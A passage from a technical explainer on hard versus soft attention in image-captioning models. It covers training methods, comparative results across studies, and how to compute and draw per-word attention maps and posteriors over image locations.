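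The third remedy changes the model as well as the estimate. For each training image, with probability 0.5, Xu and colleagues replaced the sampled location with its expected value, which is the set of attention weights. For about half of the images, the decoder therefore received the weighted average used in soft attention, and ordinary backpropagation could train the weights. Xu and colleagues found that this remedy and the entropy term made training more robust.

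The published "hard" model is therefore partly soft, and its decoder learned to work from both single annotation vectors and blends of them. At test time, it could write captions from sampled locations, the highest-weighted location or the average. Xu and colleagues defined hard attention as returning a sampled vector at every step, but did not separately state which option produced the captions they scored. Anyone who runs their released code, arctic-captions, should check this setting before treating its maps as a record of sampled locations, because no location is sampled when the decoder receives the average.

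### Conflicting results on caption quality

Xu and colleagues compared the two forms on three datasets in 2015. Flickr8k is a smaller collection of 8,000 photographs.

| Dataset | BLEU-4, soft | BLEU-4, hard | METEOR, soft | METEOR, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flickr8k | 19.5 | 21.3 | 18.93 | 20.30 |
| Flickr30k | 19.1 | 19.9 | 18.49 | 18.46 |
| COCO | 24.3 | 25.0 | 23.90 | 23.04 |

Hard attention has the higher BLEU-4 score on all three datasets. Its METEOR score is clearly higher on Flickr8k, about the same on Flickr30k and lower on COCO. The scores come from single models, with no measure of how much they vary between training runs, so the 0.7-point BLEU-4 difference on COCO could be partly luck. Xu and colleagues used BLEU on a validation set to decide when to stop training, because BLEU and log-likelihood were no longer correlated late in training. The scores therefore don't show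 which form reached the better log-likelihood. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of sampling, because the hard model spent half its training on blends and only the soft model had the coverage penalty and the gate.

Five years later, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2020) got the opposite result in *Bayesian Attention Modules*. They trained both forms on COCO with a newer LSTM captioner, which attends to boxes from an object detector instead of a grid. Soft attention scored higher than hard attention on BLEU-4 (32.2 against 26.5), CIDEr (104.0 against 84.4) and METEOR (26.1 against 23.3). Fan and colleagues found it difficult to make hard attention work well and blamed the high variance of the gradients. They were proposing an alternative to both forms and had less reason to tune the hard baseline, but a gap of almost 20 CIDEr points is too large to dismiss as careless tuning. Soft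 attention also did better in a 2023 comparison by Vashisht and Ramaswamy, with twice the BLEU-4 score of hard attention at equal computing time.

It is unclear from these studies why hard attention does worse. The possible explanations call for different remedies: choosing one location could be a bad way to predict words, the lower bound could be a bad objective, or the sampled gradient could be too noisy to train on.

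### Separating the loose bound from the noisy gradient

Deng and colleagues separated these explanations in 2018 experiments on translation and visual question answering, not captioning. They trained models with soft attention, with the exact log-likelihood (the logarithm of the exact averaged prediction), and with two versions of hard attention. One version computed the bound exactly by going through every location, and the other estimated it from a single sample. Any difference between those two comes from sampling, while the difference between the exactly computed bound and the exact log-likelihood comes from the bound. At test time, all the models except soft attention averaged their predictions over every location, so test-time noise doesn't affect these comparisons.

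| Training objective | Translation: perplexity | Translation: BLEU | Questions: loss | Questions: score | Translation: entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft attention | 7.17 | 32.77 | 1.76 | 58.93 | 1.24 |
| Exact log-likelihood | 6.34 | 33.29 | 1.69 | 60.33 | 0.82 |
| Hard attention, bound computed exactly | 7.37 | 31.40 | 1.78 | 57.60 | 0.05 |
| Hard attention, one sample | 7.38 | 31.00 | 1.82 | 56.30 | 0.07 |

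Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing among. The loss for question answering is the negative log-likelihood. Lower is better for both.

The exact log-likelihood gave the best results on every measure of quality, although it treats each word as coming from a single location. Predicting from one location was therefore not what limited hard attention's performance in these tasks. Replacing the log-likelihood with the bound lowered translation scores by 1.89 BLEU and question-answering scores by 2.73 points, and sampling lowered them by another 0.40 and 1.30. Deng and colleagues give 30.42 BLEU instead of 31.00 for the sampled model in another table, which would increase the drop from sampling in translation to 0.98. With either figure, the bound accounts for at least about two thirds of the total drop.

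This may not contradict Fan and colleagues, who blamed the variance, because Deng and colleagues trained their sampled models with a much better baseline than a moving average. For each word, they computed the probability soft attention would give it and subtracted the logarithm of that probability from the reward, which then measured whether the sampled location did better than the blend. They found this baseline necessary for adequate training. With a weaker one, sampling could easily hurt results more than the bound does, so the small effect of sampling in the table probably doesn't carry over to a captioner trained with the 2015 recipe. Computing soft attention at every training step also removes any saving from looking at only one location.

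The bound also affects the entropy of the attention weights. If Deng and colleagues used natural logarithms, the soft model's entropy is about that of an even split over three or four source words, while hard attention's entropy of 0.05 corresponds to a weight of about 0.99 on one word. The model trained on the exact log-likelihood falls between them, at 0.82. Hard attention had almost no entropy even when trained without sampling, so its sharpness comes from the objective, not from sampling noise.

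In the earlier example of a picture with a dog and a frisbee, attending to either object's location gives that object's word a probability of 0.72 and the other object's word 0.01. Suppose that after the same opening words, 60 percent of the human captions continue with "dog" and 40 percent with "frisbee". The model has to assign its weights before it knows which word comes next. If the decoder stays fixed, the average log-likelihood is highest with a weight of 0.60 on the dog. The bound, however, is linear in the weights, so it is highest with all the weight on the dog. A model trained on the bound therefore tends to commit to one location even where the next word is uncertain, which is a reason for caution in reading its sharp maps as confidence.

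### Better ways to train the choice of location

**Exact enumeration.** Exact enumeration removes both problems by computing the log-likelihood over all locations, and it usually passes the weighted average on to the next step. For a mini-batch of 64 captions, 196 locations and a vocabulary of 10,000 words, the model computes 125 million word scores per step. At four bytes each, they take up half a gigabyte, or about 5 gigabytes for ten-word captions if training keeps them all for the backward pass. With 36 object regions instead of a grid, the total falls to about 0.9 gigabytes. Enumeration is the obvious first choice for a captioner over object regions, and a modern graphics card can probably handle it on a 14 by 14 grid as well.

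**Variational attention.** This tightens the bound by drawing locations from a better distribution during training. Hard attention draws them from the attention weights, which the model computes without knowing the next word. Deng and colleagues added an inference network, a second network that also receives the correct output and proposes locations in the light of it. If $q$ is its distribution over locations and $\alpha$ the attention weights, the objective for one word $y$ becomes

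$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim q}\big[\log p(y \mid s, \mathbf{a})\big] - \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \alpha) \;\le\; \log p(y \mid \mathbf{a})$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far $q$ is from $\alpha$ and is zero when they are the same. Setting $q = \alpha$ gives the hard-attention bound. The bound is exact when $q$ equals the posterior over locations, which is the probability, given the word, that each location was the one used. In the two-location example, the posterior is 0.07/0.22 = 0.32 for the first location and 0.68 for the second. The first term is then −1.21 and the divergence is 0.31. Their difference before rounding is −1.51, the true log-likelihood. The divergence also trains the attention weights by moving them towards the locations that explain the word.

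In translation, variational attention with one sample had a BLEU score of 33.30, a perplexity of 6.17 and an entropy of 0.52. Its BLEU score was level with that of exact enumeration, and its perplexity was somewhat better. On a larger English-to-German dataset it scored 24.98, against 24.10 for soft attention. In visual question answering, the one-sample version had a slightly better log-likelihood than soft attention but answered less well, scoring 57.52 against 58.93. Deng and colleagues also had to design the inference network specially for this task. The model doesn't use this network when it predicts new outputs, so the extra computation happens only in training. Variational attention makes sense when there are too many locations to enumerate, or when someone also wants the posterior for analysing captions afterwards.

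In wake-sleep training, the model draws several sequences per caption and gives more influence to those that predicted the caption well. If it samples from the attention weights in the two-location example and draws each location once, the first location gets 1/6 of the influence and the second gets 5/6, in proportion to 0.1 and 0.5. The corresponding bound takes the logarithm of an average over several draws, so it gets closer to the log-likelihood as the number of draws grows. In the example, the bound rises from −1.82 with one draw to −1.70 with two and −1.59 with five, while the true log-likelihood is −1.51.

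Ba and colleagues combined this with an inference network and with baselines computed from the same draws. They compared it only with the lower bound of ordinary hard attention, not with soft attention. The first task was to classify handwritten digits of random size and position from four glimpses. With baselines, the error was 1.81 percent for the ordinary bound and 1.62 percent for wake-sleep training. Without them it was 3.11 and 2.59 percent, so the baselines mattered more than the choice of method. They then trained captioners on Flickr8k, using attention that chose both a location and a layer of the convolutional network, and therefore a scale. Wake-sleep training scored 17.8 on BLEU-4 and the ordinary bound 17.2, but on BLEU-1 wake-sleep training scored 61.1 and the ordinary bound 62.3. Wake-sleep sped up training more than it improved the captions. Deng and colleagues also tried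 wake-sleep training, with five samples, and got a perplexity of 6.41 in translation. This was slightly worse than variational attention with one sample, and it used more memory. Wake-sleep training is most useful where ordinary hard attention stops improving early in training.

**Gumbel-Softmax** avoids REINFORCE. It adds a random number from a Gumbel distribution to each location's score. The location with the highest total is an exact sample from the attention weights, but picking it outright would block the gradient. The method instead divides the totals by a temperature and applies a softmax, which gives random weights that are close to a single location at low temperatures and spread across locations at high ones. Backpropagation then works as in soft attention. However, the decoder trains on approximate samples, and a temperature low enough to make them exact makes the gradient noisy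 again. Deng and colleagues got a perplexity of 6.51 this way, better than soft attention's 7.17, and found the result sensitive to the temperature. Because adding it to an existing soft model takes only a few lines of code, it is sensible to try before building an inference network.

Fan and colleagues went further and stopped selecting a single location. Their model multiplies each unnormalized weight by random noise and rescales the weights to sum to one, so every context vector is a random blend of image features. On COCO it scored 32.8 on BLEU-4 and 104.5 on CIDEr, slightly higher than their soft attention model. At test time it uses the expected weights and behaves like soft attention. It may be worth adopting for its captions, but it provides no sampled location to inspect.

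None of these methods transfers easily to a Transformer captioner. Deng and colleagues noted that the best translation models of 2018 already made the equivalent of 150 attention choices per word, and averaging over all their combinations becomes unmanageable.

### Signs of failed training

A hard-attention model can fail without producing obviously bad captions, because the decoder also receives the previous words and the average of the whole image. Several measurements on validation images help detect such failures.

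- The model draws the same few locations for every word and every image. Ba and colleagues saw a similar collapse on the digit task, where the model trained on the ordinary bound quickly settled on one glimpse scale for all images. A location with a weight of 0.001 comes up about once in a thousand words, so the model rarely gets a chance to correct the mistake. They cured it by raising the temperature of the sampling distribution, adding an entropy term and encouraging the model to view all locations. Low entropy alone is not a sign of collapse, since the working translation models had an entropy of 0.05 to 0.07. The draws should vary from one image to the next.
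- The entropy stays near its maximum of 5.28. Either the noise is drowning out the reward or the entropy term is too strong. Deng and colleagues met this problem when they sampled blends from a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over sets of weights. From a random start the inference network drifted to uniform settings, and they had to train the rest of the model first.
- The captions' log-likelihood barely changes when someone replaces the sampled locations with locations drawn at random. The decoder has then learned to write without the context vector, and the sampled locations explain almost nothing about the words.
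- The reward minus the baseline has the same sign for nearly all the captions in a mini-batch. The baseline is lagging behind the model or does not fit captions of that length.
- Captions improve sharply when the decoder receives the weighted average instead of a sample. In a model trained on both, this suggests that the decoder has come to rely on the blends.

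## What the sampled location tells a reader

A properly trained hard-attention captioner can record the one location it sampled for each word, which a soft-attention captioner cannot do. To find out where "frisbee" came from, a reader can check the sampled location, the attention weights or the posterior over locations, and these may indicate different parts of the picture.

The weights give the probability that the model will look at each location. The sampled location is where it looked in this run. If a reader knows that the model wrote "frisbee" but not which location it sampled, the posterior over locations gives the probability that it looked at each one.

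Only the posterior takes the word into account. The model computes the weights and draws a location before it chooses the word, so the same hidden state gives the same weight map whether the model then writes "frisbee", "ball" or "dog".

### The brightest spot and the source of the word

In an invented example, the model has written "A woman is throwing a", and three locations share all the weight for the next word. The decoder's probability for "frisbee" depends on which of them it receives. Bayes' rule multiplies each weight by that probability and rescales the products to sum to one:

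$$P(s_{ti}=1 \mid y_t) = \frac{\alpha_{ti}\; p(y_t \mid \text{location } i)}{\sum_k \alpha_{tk}\; p(y_t \mid \text{location } k)}$$

| Location | Weight | Probability of "frisbee" from there | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman's face | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.030 | 0.14 |
| Frisbee | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.180 | 0.84 |
| Grass | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.02 |

The face is the brightest spot on the weight map, but when the model writes "frisbee", it is six times as likely to have sampled the frisbee as the face. In 1,000 runs from this state, the model would sample the face about 600 times and write "frisbee" in 30 of those runs. It would sample the frisbee about 300 times and write the word in 180 of those runs. It would also write the word in 5 runs where it sampled the grass. So 180 of the 215 runs that produce the word would use the frisbee's annotation vector.

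The log of sampled locations shows which vector the model used, so a reader who has it doesn't need the posterior for that. The probabilities in the third column are still worth computing, because the model can use a location that doesn't support the word. In 30 of the 215 runs, the log would list the face, which doesn't explain the word "frisbee" because the word has a probability of only 0.05 from there, compared with an average of 0.215 over the draws.

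The posterior is more useful when there is no log, or when a person wrote the caption and the question is which location would best account for each word. The posterior also depends on how the system picks words. The figures above assume that the system draws each word at random from its probabilities. If it always writes the most probable word instead, sampling the frisbee always produces "frisbee", since 0.6 is more than half. Sampling the face or the grass produces "frisbee" only if no other word has a probability above 0.05, which is unlikely, so nearly all of the posterior would fall on the frisbee.

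For some words, the posterior adds nothing to the attention weights. If the decoder gives "a" a probability of 0.9 from every location, the posterior for "a" is 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the same as the weights. The face is then the most likely location, but the model would have been just as likely to write "a" from the grass. Before interpreting a bright spot, it therefore helps to compare the posterior map with the weight map.

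### The posterior for a whole caption

The calculation for "frisbee" holds the decoder's state fixed, along with the earlier words and samples. It takes 196 predictions, one per location, which a graphics card can compute in one batch. With a log of the earlier samples, the calculation takes little enough computing time to repeat for every word.

Without the log, the earlier samples are unknown too, so an exact posterior has to cover every possible sequence of locations, as the exact averaged prediction does. For a nine-word caption, that is about $4 \times 10^{20}$ sequences. The exact sum can't be computed one step at a time, as it can in some models with hidden choices, because that requires each step to depend on only a limited number of recent choices, and the LSTM's state depends on all of them.

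Later words also give evidence about earlier locations, because the location sampled for "frisbee" changes the hidden state and so the probabilities of everything that follows. If the next word, "in", is three times as probable when the face was sampled as when either of the other two locations was, the posterior probability of the face for "frisbee" rises from 0.14 to 0.33. The probabilities of the other two go from 0.84 and 0.02 to 0.65 and 0.02.

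One approximation is to draw many sequences of locations for the given caption and weight each by the probability it gave to that caption, as in wake-sleep training. For long captions, a few heavily weighted sequences can dominate the result, so the method may need many draws. Another option is the inference network that Deng and colleagues trained for variational attention, which proposes locations after reading the whole output. In one of their German-to-English examples, it aligned "actually" and "violent" better than the attention weights did because it had access to the next word.

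An approximation that needs less computation includes only the locations with the highest weights. Shankar, Garg and Sarawagi (2018), in *Surprisingly Easy Hard-Attention for Sequence to Sequence Learning*, trained translation models that average predictions over only the six highest-weighted source positions. On English-to-Vietnamese, this scored 27.1 BLEU with a beam of four candidate translations, the same as averaging over every position, and training took only 20 to 30 percent longer than with soft attention.

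Six positions may be too few for a captioner on a 14 by 14 grid. In the earlier example, where one location scored 5 and the rest 0, the top six locations together hold only about 0.45 of the weight. A posterior computed from those six would assign zero to the other 190, even though the sampled location had a more than even chance of being among them. For a single word, it is safer to compute all 196 predictions.

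### Attention computed with the word in hand

Other researchers have tried to supply the missing information by using the output word to compute or train attention. Liu, Ren and colleagues (2022), in *Prophet Attention*, call the problem "deviated focus". In a caption from a strong soft-attention model, they found that the most attended regions matched the decoder's input words better than its output words. When the model described the colour of a red umbrella, it gave the most weight to the woman holding it and wrote "yellow". Two words later, it gave the most weight to the umbrella but wrote "wearing", which describes the woman.

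Translation research gives the clearest measurement of how much knowing the output word helps in finding its source. Chatterjee, Sarawagi and Jyothi (2022), in *Accurate Online Posterior Alignments for Principled Lexically-Constrained Decoding*, trained an extra attention module to match each translated word to its source word. One version received the word just written, and the other did not. On German-to-English, the error rate against alignments marked by people was 15.5 percent with the word and 23.4 percent without it. Knowing the word lowered the error rate in all ten translation directions, by 4.0 to 11.5 points.

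Even without a trained module, reading the attention one step late helps. For German-to-English translation, Chatterjee and colleagues report an error of 32.4 percent when the attention comes from the step that produced the word, and 20.0 percent with an earlier method that uses the next step, when the word is an input. In a captioner, how late to read the attention depends on when a word first affects the weights. This happens one word later in the decoder that Liu and colleagues describe, and two words later in the captioner of Xu and colleagues. In Xu's captioner, the first weights that can reflect "frisbee" in "A woman is throwing a frisbee in a park" are therefore those for the "a" before "park". Those weights also have to help predict another word, so even the late map doesn't reflect "frisbee" alone.

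These error rates measure plausibility. Chatterjee and colleagues trained their module after freezing the translation model, and in ordinary translation the module doesn't affect which word the model outputs. The module identifies the matching source word more accurately, but this doesn't show that the translation model relied on that word.

In *Posterior Attention Models for Sequence to Sequence Learning*, Shankar and Sarawagi (2019) built the posterior into the model. Their model averages predictions instead of vectors and, once it has an output word, passes the posterior attention to the next step. In the frisbee example, the next step would receive attention weights of 0.14, 0.84 and 0.02 instead of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. On five translation tasks and two tasks of producing inflected word forms, these models had better BLEU scores and more accurate alignments than existing attention models.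 Shankar and Sarawagi did not test captioning.

Prophet Attention, which Liu and colleagues built for captioning, uses the word only in training. The model first generates a whole sentence, and a second LSTM reads it in both directions. The attention function then computes new weights $\hat{\alpha}_t$ from a state that includes the word, and training penalizes the difference from the ordinary weights:

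$$L_{\text{Att}} = \sum_t \lVert \alpha_t - \hat{\alpha}_t \rVert_1$$

A single word can be ambiguous, as when "black" could refer to either the shirt or the trousers in a picture that shows both in black, so Liu and colleagues averaged the new weights over all the words of a noun phrase. They left out words such as "of" and "the", which have no matching region.

This training raised a widely used soft-attention captioner's F1$_{\text{loc}}$ on Flickr30k Entities, a score out of 100 for attending to the right region, from 12.1 to 15.3. Its CIDEr score rose from 57.0 to 60.8. The result depended heavily on the penalty's strength. Tripling the penalty from its best setting reduced the location score to 8.2, and a tenfold increase reduced it to 1.0. Liu and colleagues explain that each step's weights move towards those of the next step, so a strong penalty pulls all of them towards the weights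 for the last word.

When the trained model writes a new caption, it goes back to ordinary attention because it hasn't chosen the next word yet. Its maps are better predictions of where in the image the next word belongs, but they still can't reflect the word the model ends up choosing.

### What sampling guarantees

If hard attention samples location $i$ for a word, the context vector $\hat{\mathbf{z}}_t$ is that location's annotation vector, $\mathbf{a}_i$, and no other location's annotation vector enters it.

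In a hard attention model, if the previous state and the sampled location are kept fixed, replacing the annotation vector of any other location with random numbers doesn't change the probabilities for the next word. In a soft model, the same edit would change the context vector in proportion to the location's weight, which is never zero. A soft map can therefore show that a location had little weight, but it can't show that the location had no effect.

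The sampled location has to stay fixed in this check because the other 195 vectors help determine which location is sampled. For example, a new object in one corner can lower the chance of sampling a location in the opposite corner. The guarantee also does not hold if the decoder receives the weighted average.

The guarantee covers the visual input for one word, but the decoder also gets information about the picture from other sources. If the map for "frisbee" shows a single sampled location on the woman's hand, the model may still have used information from the frisbee to write the word.

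### How the rest of the picture reaches the decoder

One way the model can get information from locations it didn't sample is through the LSTM's starting memory, which is computed from the average of all 196 annotation vectors. A frisbee that covers four locations makes up about 2 percent of that average. The forget gates determine how much of the starting memory remains by the sixth word. If a gate stays at 0.9, about 53 percent of the part it controls remains after six updates, compared with less than 2 percent if it stays at 0.5.

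Some later decoders repeat this information at every step. In the design that Liu and colleagues describe, the average of the region vectors enters the LSTM with each new word, so it cannot fade. Their captioner scored 123.5 on CIDEr on COCO with attention and 115.7 when trained without it. The version without attention thus kept about 94 percent of the score, presumably with the average as its main visual input. If such a decoder used sampling instead of soft attention, it would still receive this average at every step.

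The hidden state also carries information from the locations sampled for earlier words. By the time the model samples a location for "frisbee", it has drawn five others, and any of those could have been on the frisbee. If each had an independent 0.3 chance of landing there, the chance that at least one did is $1 - 0.7^5$, or about 83 percent. The model may therefore sample a location on the woman's hand for "frisbee" but produce the word because of the location it sampled for "throwing". Someone explaining the word should look at the locations sampled for all the words so far, not only the current one.

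Some models average predictions for the current word and pass the weighted average on to the next step. The hidden state then contains a blend of every location at every earlier step, so even the full list of sampled locations doesn't cover everything the decoder has received.

The earlier words help determine the next word. After "A woman is throwing a", a decoder without access to the image could probably rank "frisbee" and "ball" near the top. The earlier words also depend on the image, since the model generated "throwing" partly from image input. Measuring how much the current location adds requires forcing the model to use a different location and checking whether the word's probability changes.

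### How much of the image one annotation vector covers

The remaining route runs through the sampled vector itself, which depends on much more of the image than its 16 by 16 pixel square on the map. The theoretical receptive field of a feature is the region of the input that can affect it at all. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) derives the mathematics for tracing a feature back to this region, and Baeldung, a site of programming tutorials, gives the formula for its width:

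$$r_0 = 1 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (k_l - 1) \prod_{i=1}^{l-1} s_i$$

Here $k_l$ is the width of the filter in layer $l$, and $s_i$ is the stride of layer $i$, the number of positions its filter moves at a time. In VGG-19 every convolution has a width of 3 and a stride of 1, and every pooling step has a width and stride of 2. Each pooling step therefore doubles the distance in pixels between neighbouring positions in the layers above it.

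| Block | Convolutions | Pixels between positions | Width added by convolutions | Width added by pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 32 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 64 | 8 |
| 5 | 4 | 16 | 128 | not used |

The last convolutional layer has a theoretical receptive field 252 pixels wide (1 starting pixel, plus 236 from the convolutions and 15 from the pooling steps), which is wider than the 224-pixel input. The four locations in the middle of the grid can respond to every pixel in the crop. A corner location has most of its field outside the crop, but it still covers 134 by 134 pixels, or 36 percent of the crop.

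Most of these pixels have little influence. In *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) measured a pixel's influence by how much the feature changes when the pixel changes slightly. A pixel at the centre of the field can affect the feature through many paths across the layers, while one at the edge has very few, so in simple networks influence falls off from the centre roughly like a bell curve. The theoretical field grows in proportion to the number of layers, but the effective field, where influence is more than negligible, grows only with the square root of that number.

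The simplest case that Luo and colleagues analyse, with equal filter weights and no nonlinear functions, allows a rough estimate for VGG-19. If pooling counts as averaging, the influence of the input pixels follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 30 pixels. Two standard deviations on either side of the centre span about 122 pixels, roughly half the width of the theoretical field. Only about 4 percent of the total influence comes from the 16 by 16 patch that the location stands for on the map. A trained VGG network will differ from this estimate, and its effective field could be wider, since Luo and colleagues observed that in some deep networks the field starts small and grows during training.

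So if the model samples a location on the woman's hand, the frisbee 40 pixels away is well within the area that influences that location's vector. The guarantee excludes the annotation vectors of locations on the frisbee, but not the frisbee's pixels. Shankar and colleagues make the same point about translation, where attending to one encoder state does not mean attending to one source word, because each state also encodes the surrounding words. Unselected pixels have no influence on the vector only if the model encodes nothing but the pixels it has selected.

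### Why a decisive map can be wrong

A map of the sampled location always shows one bright square, whether the model gave that location a weight of 0.99 or drew it from 196 locations with equal weights of about 0.005. The location's weight should therefore appear beside the map, so that readers can tell whether the model weighted it much more heavily than the others.

Low entropy in the weights is also poor evidence that the map is right, because entropy measures only how the weights are spread, not whether the favoured location supports the word. If further training changed the weights in the frisbee example from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.98 on the face and 0.01 on each of the others, the entropy would fall from 0.90 to 0.11 and the map would look far more decisive. But the probability of writing "frisbee" would also fall, from 0.215 to about 0.056. If the model wrote the word anyway, the posterior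 would put 0.88 on the face, because the model would almost never draw another location. Both the weights and the posterior would then be concentrated on a location that hardly supports the word.

Hard attention's training objective makes it prone to such maps. The hard-attention models that Deng and colleagues trained had nearly zero attention entropy, but they did not translate better than the soft ones. Sharper weights did not help soft attention much either. Shankar and colleagues tried replacing the softmax with sparsemax, which can set weights to exactly zero. With a beam of four, sparsemax matched ordinary soft attention on one of five translation tasks and scored lower on the other four.

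### Different maps for the same caption

Two runs of a hard-attention model can produce the same caption after sampling different locations. If two runs reach the state in the frisbee example and both write "frisbee", the chance that they sampled the same location is the sum of the squared posterior probabilities, or 72 percent. If each word in a nine-word caption independently had a 72 percent chance of a match, the two runs would match on all nine only about 5 percent of the time.

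Each log accurately records its own run. On a 14 by 14 grid, many of the disagreements will be between neighbouring locations whose vectors share most of their input, so they hardly matter. But if one run sampled the frisbee and the other sampled the grass, the caption did not require either location, and a reader who saw only one map could not have known this.

Repeating the run helps, but what the samples show depends on how it is repeated. If the model must reproduce the original caption while sampling new locations, the samples for "frisbee" follow the attention weights, with about 60 percent on the face. Weighting each sample by the probability the model gave the word at that location then gives the posterior. If the model instead chooses the word freely each time and only the runs that produced "frisbee" are kept, about 84 percent of the samples fall on the frisbee.

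Someone who needs one repeatable location per word can always take the highest-weighted one, which in the frisbee example would be the face on every run, though this lowers quality somewhat. Shankar and colleagues tested this with three of the translation models they had trained on the six highest-weighted positions. Using only the top position at test time lowered BLEU by 0.2 to 0.6 points, but the models still scored higher than soft attention. A model that also used a single position during training scored only about 16 BLEU on English-to-Vietnamese, compared with 25.7 for two positions.

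## Drawing and reading the map for each word

A soft-attention map starts as 196 numbers that sum to one. Xu and colleagues turned them into a picture in a few steps, which anyone with a similar captioner can repeat:

1. Save the weights as the model writes each word, and arrange them as a 14 by 14 grid in the order the encoder uses.
2. Enlarge the grid 16 times, to match the 224 by 224 pixel crop.
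3. Smooth the result with a Gaussian filter, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it.
4. Lay the result over the cropped image, with white for high weights, and print the word beside it.

Two indexing mistakes produce maps that look normal but are wrong. Reading the grid by columns instead of rows flips the map about its diagonal, and saving an extra entry for the start of the sentence shifts every map by one word.

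### What the picture adds to the numbers

Enlarging the map turns its 196 weights into 50,176 pixels, so each weight covers a 16-by-16 square of pixels. The map holds no detail finer than that, so if the bright area seems to follow the outline of a frisbee, the match comes from smoothing or luck.

Smoothing can also move a peak. Xu and colleagues describe their filter only as Gaussian, so suppose it has a standard deviation of 20 pixels. A single location with all the weight becomes a blob about three grid squares wide at half its maximum brightness. Two equal peaks with one square between them merge into a single blob, brightest over the middle square, even if the model gave that location almost no weight. The unsmoothed grid shows which location had the most weight.

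Brightness is the easiest thing to get wrong because plotting software often stretches each map so that its lowest value is black and its highest is white. The earlier example, with a weight of 0.43 at one location and 0.003 at the other 195, then looks identical to a nearly even map with 0.0056 at that location and 0.0051 at the others. Their entropies are 3.68 and 5.28. Using one brightness scale for the whole caption avoids this problem, as does printing the highest weight and the entropy under each map.

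The crop also affects where the map belongs on the photograph. For a 640 by 480 pixel photograph, the square crop given to the model covers only the middle 420 by 420 pixels. If someone stretches the map over the whole photograph, a spot at the left edge of the crop appears 110 pixels too far left, which can be enough to move it from one person to another.

These choices affect how convincing a map looks. Zhao, Li and Berger (2023), in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, asked people whether maps from an image classifier fitted an object in the picture. They showed the maps as plain masks, contour lines or heatmaps, and the format changed people's judgements. People more readily accepted maps that spilled over the object than maps that covered too little of it, and they favoured maps whose values were close to all-or-nothing. Blurring makes the map of a small object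 spill over it, so smoothing probably makes readers more willing to accept the map.

### Which map to draw for hard attention

Xu and colleagues give these drawing steps for the soft model only. For hard attention, one could draw four things, each of which shows something different.

| What to draw | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| The logged sample | Which location supplied the visual input for this word in this run? |
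| Samples from many complete runs | How much does the location vary from run to run? |
| The attention weights | Where was the model likely to look before it chose the word? |
| The posterior over locations | Given the word, which location probably supplied the input? |

The logged sample can be shown simply as an outlined 16 by 16 square with its weight printed beside it. Smoothing the square would wrongly suggest that the model also used neighbouring locations.

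Repeated samples are useful when the earlier locations vary too. Samples from a single fixed state only approximate the weights, and they converge slowly. With 100 samples, a location with a weight of 0.3 can easily come up anywhere from 21 to 39 times, so it is better to plot the weights themselves. When the weights and the posterior appear side by side, they should share one brightness scale so that the reader can see how much the word changed the map.

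### Words with no region of their own

A softmax over image locations distributes all its weight across the photograph, even for a word like "of" that no part of the photograph shows. *Knowing When to Look* (Lu, Xiong and colleagues, 2017) gave the decoder an alternative called a visual sentinel, a vector taken from the LSTM's memory. The decoder divides its attention between this vector and the image locations.

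Their grid is 7 by 7, so the softmax covers 50 candidates: 49 locations and the sentinel. If $\mathbf{v}_t$ is the sentinel and $\gamma_t$ its weight, then

$$\mathbf{v}_t = \sigma(\mathbf{W}_x\mathbf{x}_t + \mathbf{W}_h\mathbf{h}_{t-1}) \odot \tanh(\mathbf{c}_t), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{z}}_t = \gamma_t\,\mathbf{v}_t + (1-\gamma_t)\sum_{i=1}^{49}\alpha_{ti}\,\mathbf{a}_i$$

Here $\mathbf{x}_t$ is the LSTM's input, and the weights $\alpha_{ti}$ sum to one over the locations alone. Lu and colleagues call $1-\gamma_t$ the visual grounding probability of the word. (They write $\beta_t$ for the sentinel's weight. The gate of Xu and colleagues has the same symbol but the opposite meaning, since a high value there lets more of the image in.)

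The grounding probability was above 0.9 for words such as "red", "doughnuts" and "snowboard", and low for "of", "the" and "to". It also depended on context. "A" usually scored high at the start of a caption, where the model has to determine whether there is one object or several, and much lower in "on a table". In the version without the sentinel, the attention for "of" spread around the corners of the image. Adding the sentinel also improved the captions, raising CIDEr on COCO from 102.9 to 108.5.

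A low grounding probability, which means a high sentinel weight, is better read as "little need for another look at the image". The word may still be concrete. "Phone" scored fairly low because it so often follows "cell", and Lu and colleagues concede that their model cannot distinguish such words from truly non-visual ones. The image may also have played a part, because the sentinel comes from the LSTM's memory, and this LSTM too receives the average of the image features at every step. The values also depend on the training data. When the words shared by COCO and Flickr30k were ranked by grounding probability, the correlation between the two datasets was only 0.483.

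The map for each word should show each location's weight multiplied by $1-\gamma_t$. In an invented example, the brightest location has $\alpha_{ti} = 0.4$ for both "of" and "red", but the sentinel's weight $\gamma_t$ is 0.90 for "of" and 0.05 for "red". The location's real share is then 0.04 for "of" and 0.38 for "red". A map of $\alpha_{ti}$ alone would make the two words look equally visual.

### Pictures of mistakes

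One of the mistaken captions that Xu and colleagues printed with their maps is "A woman holding a clock in her hand". In the paper's appendix, the hard model's caption for the same photograph is "A woman is holding a donut in his hand", so the object is presumably round. The obvious reading of the picture is that the model looked at the right thing and mistook a round object for a clock.

That may well be what happened, but, as with the frisbee painted over with grass, a well-placed map doesn't show that the word depended on the object.

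In another caption from the set, a reader could easily look for the mistake at the wrong word. The caption reads "A man is talking on his cell phone while another man watches", with "phone" highlighted. The model has already written "cell" by then, and Lu and colleagues found that a captioner hardly needs the image at that point. The mistake probably happened at "talking" or "cell", so the maps for those words are the ones to inspect. In "A man wearing a hat and a hat on a skateboard", the second "hat" has a map like any other word, but the repetition may well come from the part of the model that generates language.

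Another problem is that Xu and colleagues chose their examples, so a reader who sees only mistakes with an intelligible map can't know how many had an unintelligible one. Even a complete set of mistakes would need to be compared with the correct captions. If maps land on the right object equally often for right and wrong words, a well-placed map for a wrong word doesn't help explain the error.

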